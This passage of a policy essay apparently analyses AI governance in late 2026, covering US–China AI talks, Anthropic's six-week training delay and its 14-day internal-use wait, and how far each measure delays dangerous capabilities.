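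The American vote was consistent with later policy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States also asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI, and in Shenzhen Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) had already noted the contrast between these public statements and the private talks. The administration is willing to deal with China directly but not through institutions in which 190 other countries have a say.

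### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company needed the time to improve security and alignment (making models reliably pursue the aims their developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

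The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect can be this small because a company that pauses alone cannot delay the first arrival of a capability by more than its lead over the next competitor. For example, if Anthropic would have reached a dangerous capability on 1 June and OpenAI on 4 June, a 42-day pause by Anthropic alone would move its own date to 13 July, but OpenAI would still get there on 4 June, only three days after the original first arrival.

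If OpenAI also waited, and the nearest Chinese company was five months behind, the same six-week wait would delay the first arrival by the full six weeks. In this example, American companies acting together could delay it by up to five months, and a longer delay would need China's cooperation too. The argument for international coordination therefore requires only that a second country be close behind the first, not that a breakthrough could happen in any country.

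The delay may still do some good. It is meant to make one company's model safer, and a company can fix a security hole in six weeks even if its rivals do not stop. The 14-day wait is more unusual because it applies to the point at which an intelligence explosion would begin, when a new model starts to help build its successor. The wait would give the company a chance to test the model first. But the halt in releases leaves outsiders studying an older public model while Anthropic keeps using newer ones internally.

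### Whom the measures cover

| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it depend on knowing the place or date? | Countries other than the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments, by political promise | Place: assumes one of the two | Not covered |
| Understanding on military AI | Both governments, on Bessent's account | Neither | Not covered |
| White House Accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | Place: assumes one of the six | Not covered |
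| Rule on rented chips | Suppliers of computing power to Chinese companies | Place: aimed at Chinese developers | Covers data centres there, but only to limit China |
| China's planned laws | Developers in China, once the laws pass | Place: China | Not covered |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | Neither | Nearly all may take part |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | Both: one company, until January | Not covered |

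Almost none of these measures depends on predicting when strong AI will arrive, which is sensible given how badly forecasters have done. Most do assume that it will emerge in the United States or China, which is reasonable for now because nearly all the developers near the frontier are there. If a French company or a hidden project elsewhere developed it instead, that country's government would have no agreed way to tell Washington or Beijing and no duty to do so. The assumption also leaves out countries that would only suffer the effects, as the Australian break-in shows on a small scale.

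Supporters can fairly call this a start. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Officials who already know whom to call will waste less time in an emergency, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommended private contacts in rival governments as one of their preparations. The September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw this emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If so, the channel might survive a quarrel between the two presidents. Trump and Xi should have another chance to fill in the details at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

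The objection is that every one of these steps leaves both countries free to build strong AI as fast as they can. The two governments have promised to talk about accidents, while the only legally binding measure is meant to keep one of them ahead. Nobody has agreed to limit a training run, admit an inspector or report a sudden advance. This description seems right, but it is a weaker criticism of the channel for discussing accidents, which requires very little of either government and could carry other kinds of message later.

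The two governments could begin by telling each other about advances in capability. Anthropic already has a written threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and other companies could adopt a similar one. A company that crossed it would tell its own government within a day, and that government would tell the other. This would cover the two countries where a breakthrough is most likely, without anyone having to predict when it would happen. But neither government could check that the other was reporting honestly, and Washington would have to tell Beijing when an American company began to pull ahead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that news makes both sides more cautious if the lead is large and more reckless if it is small.
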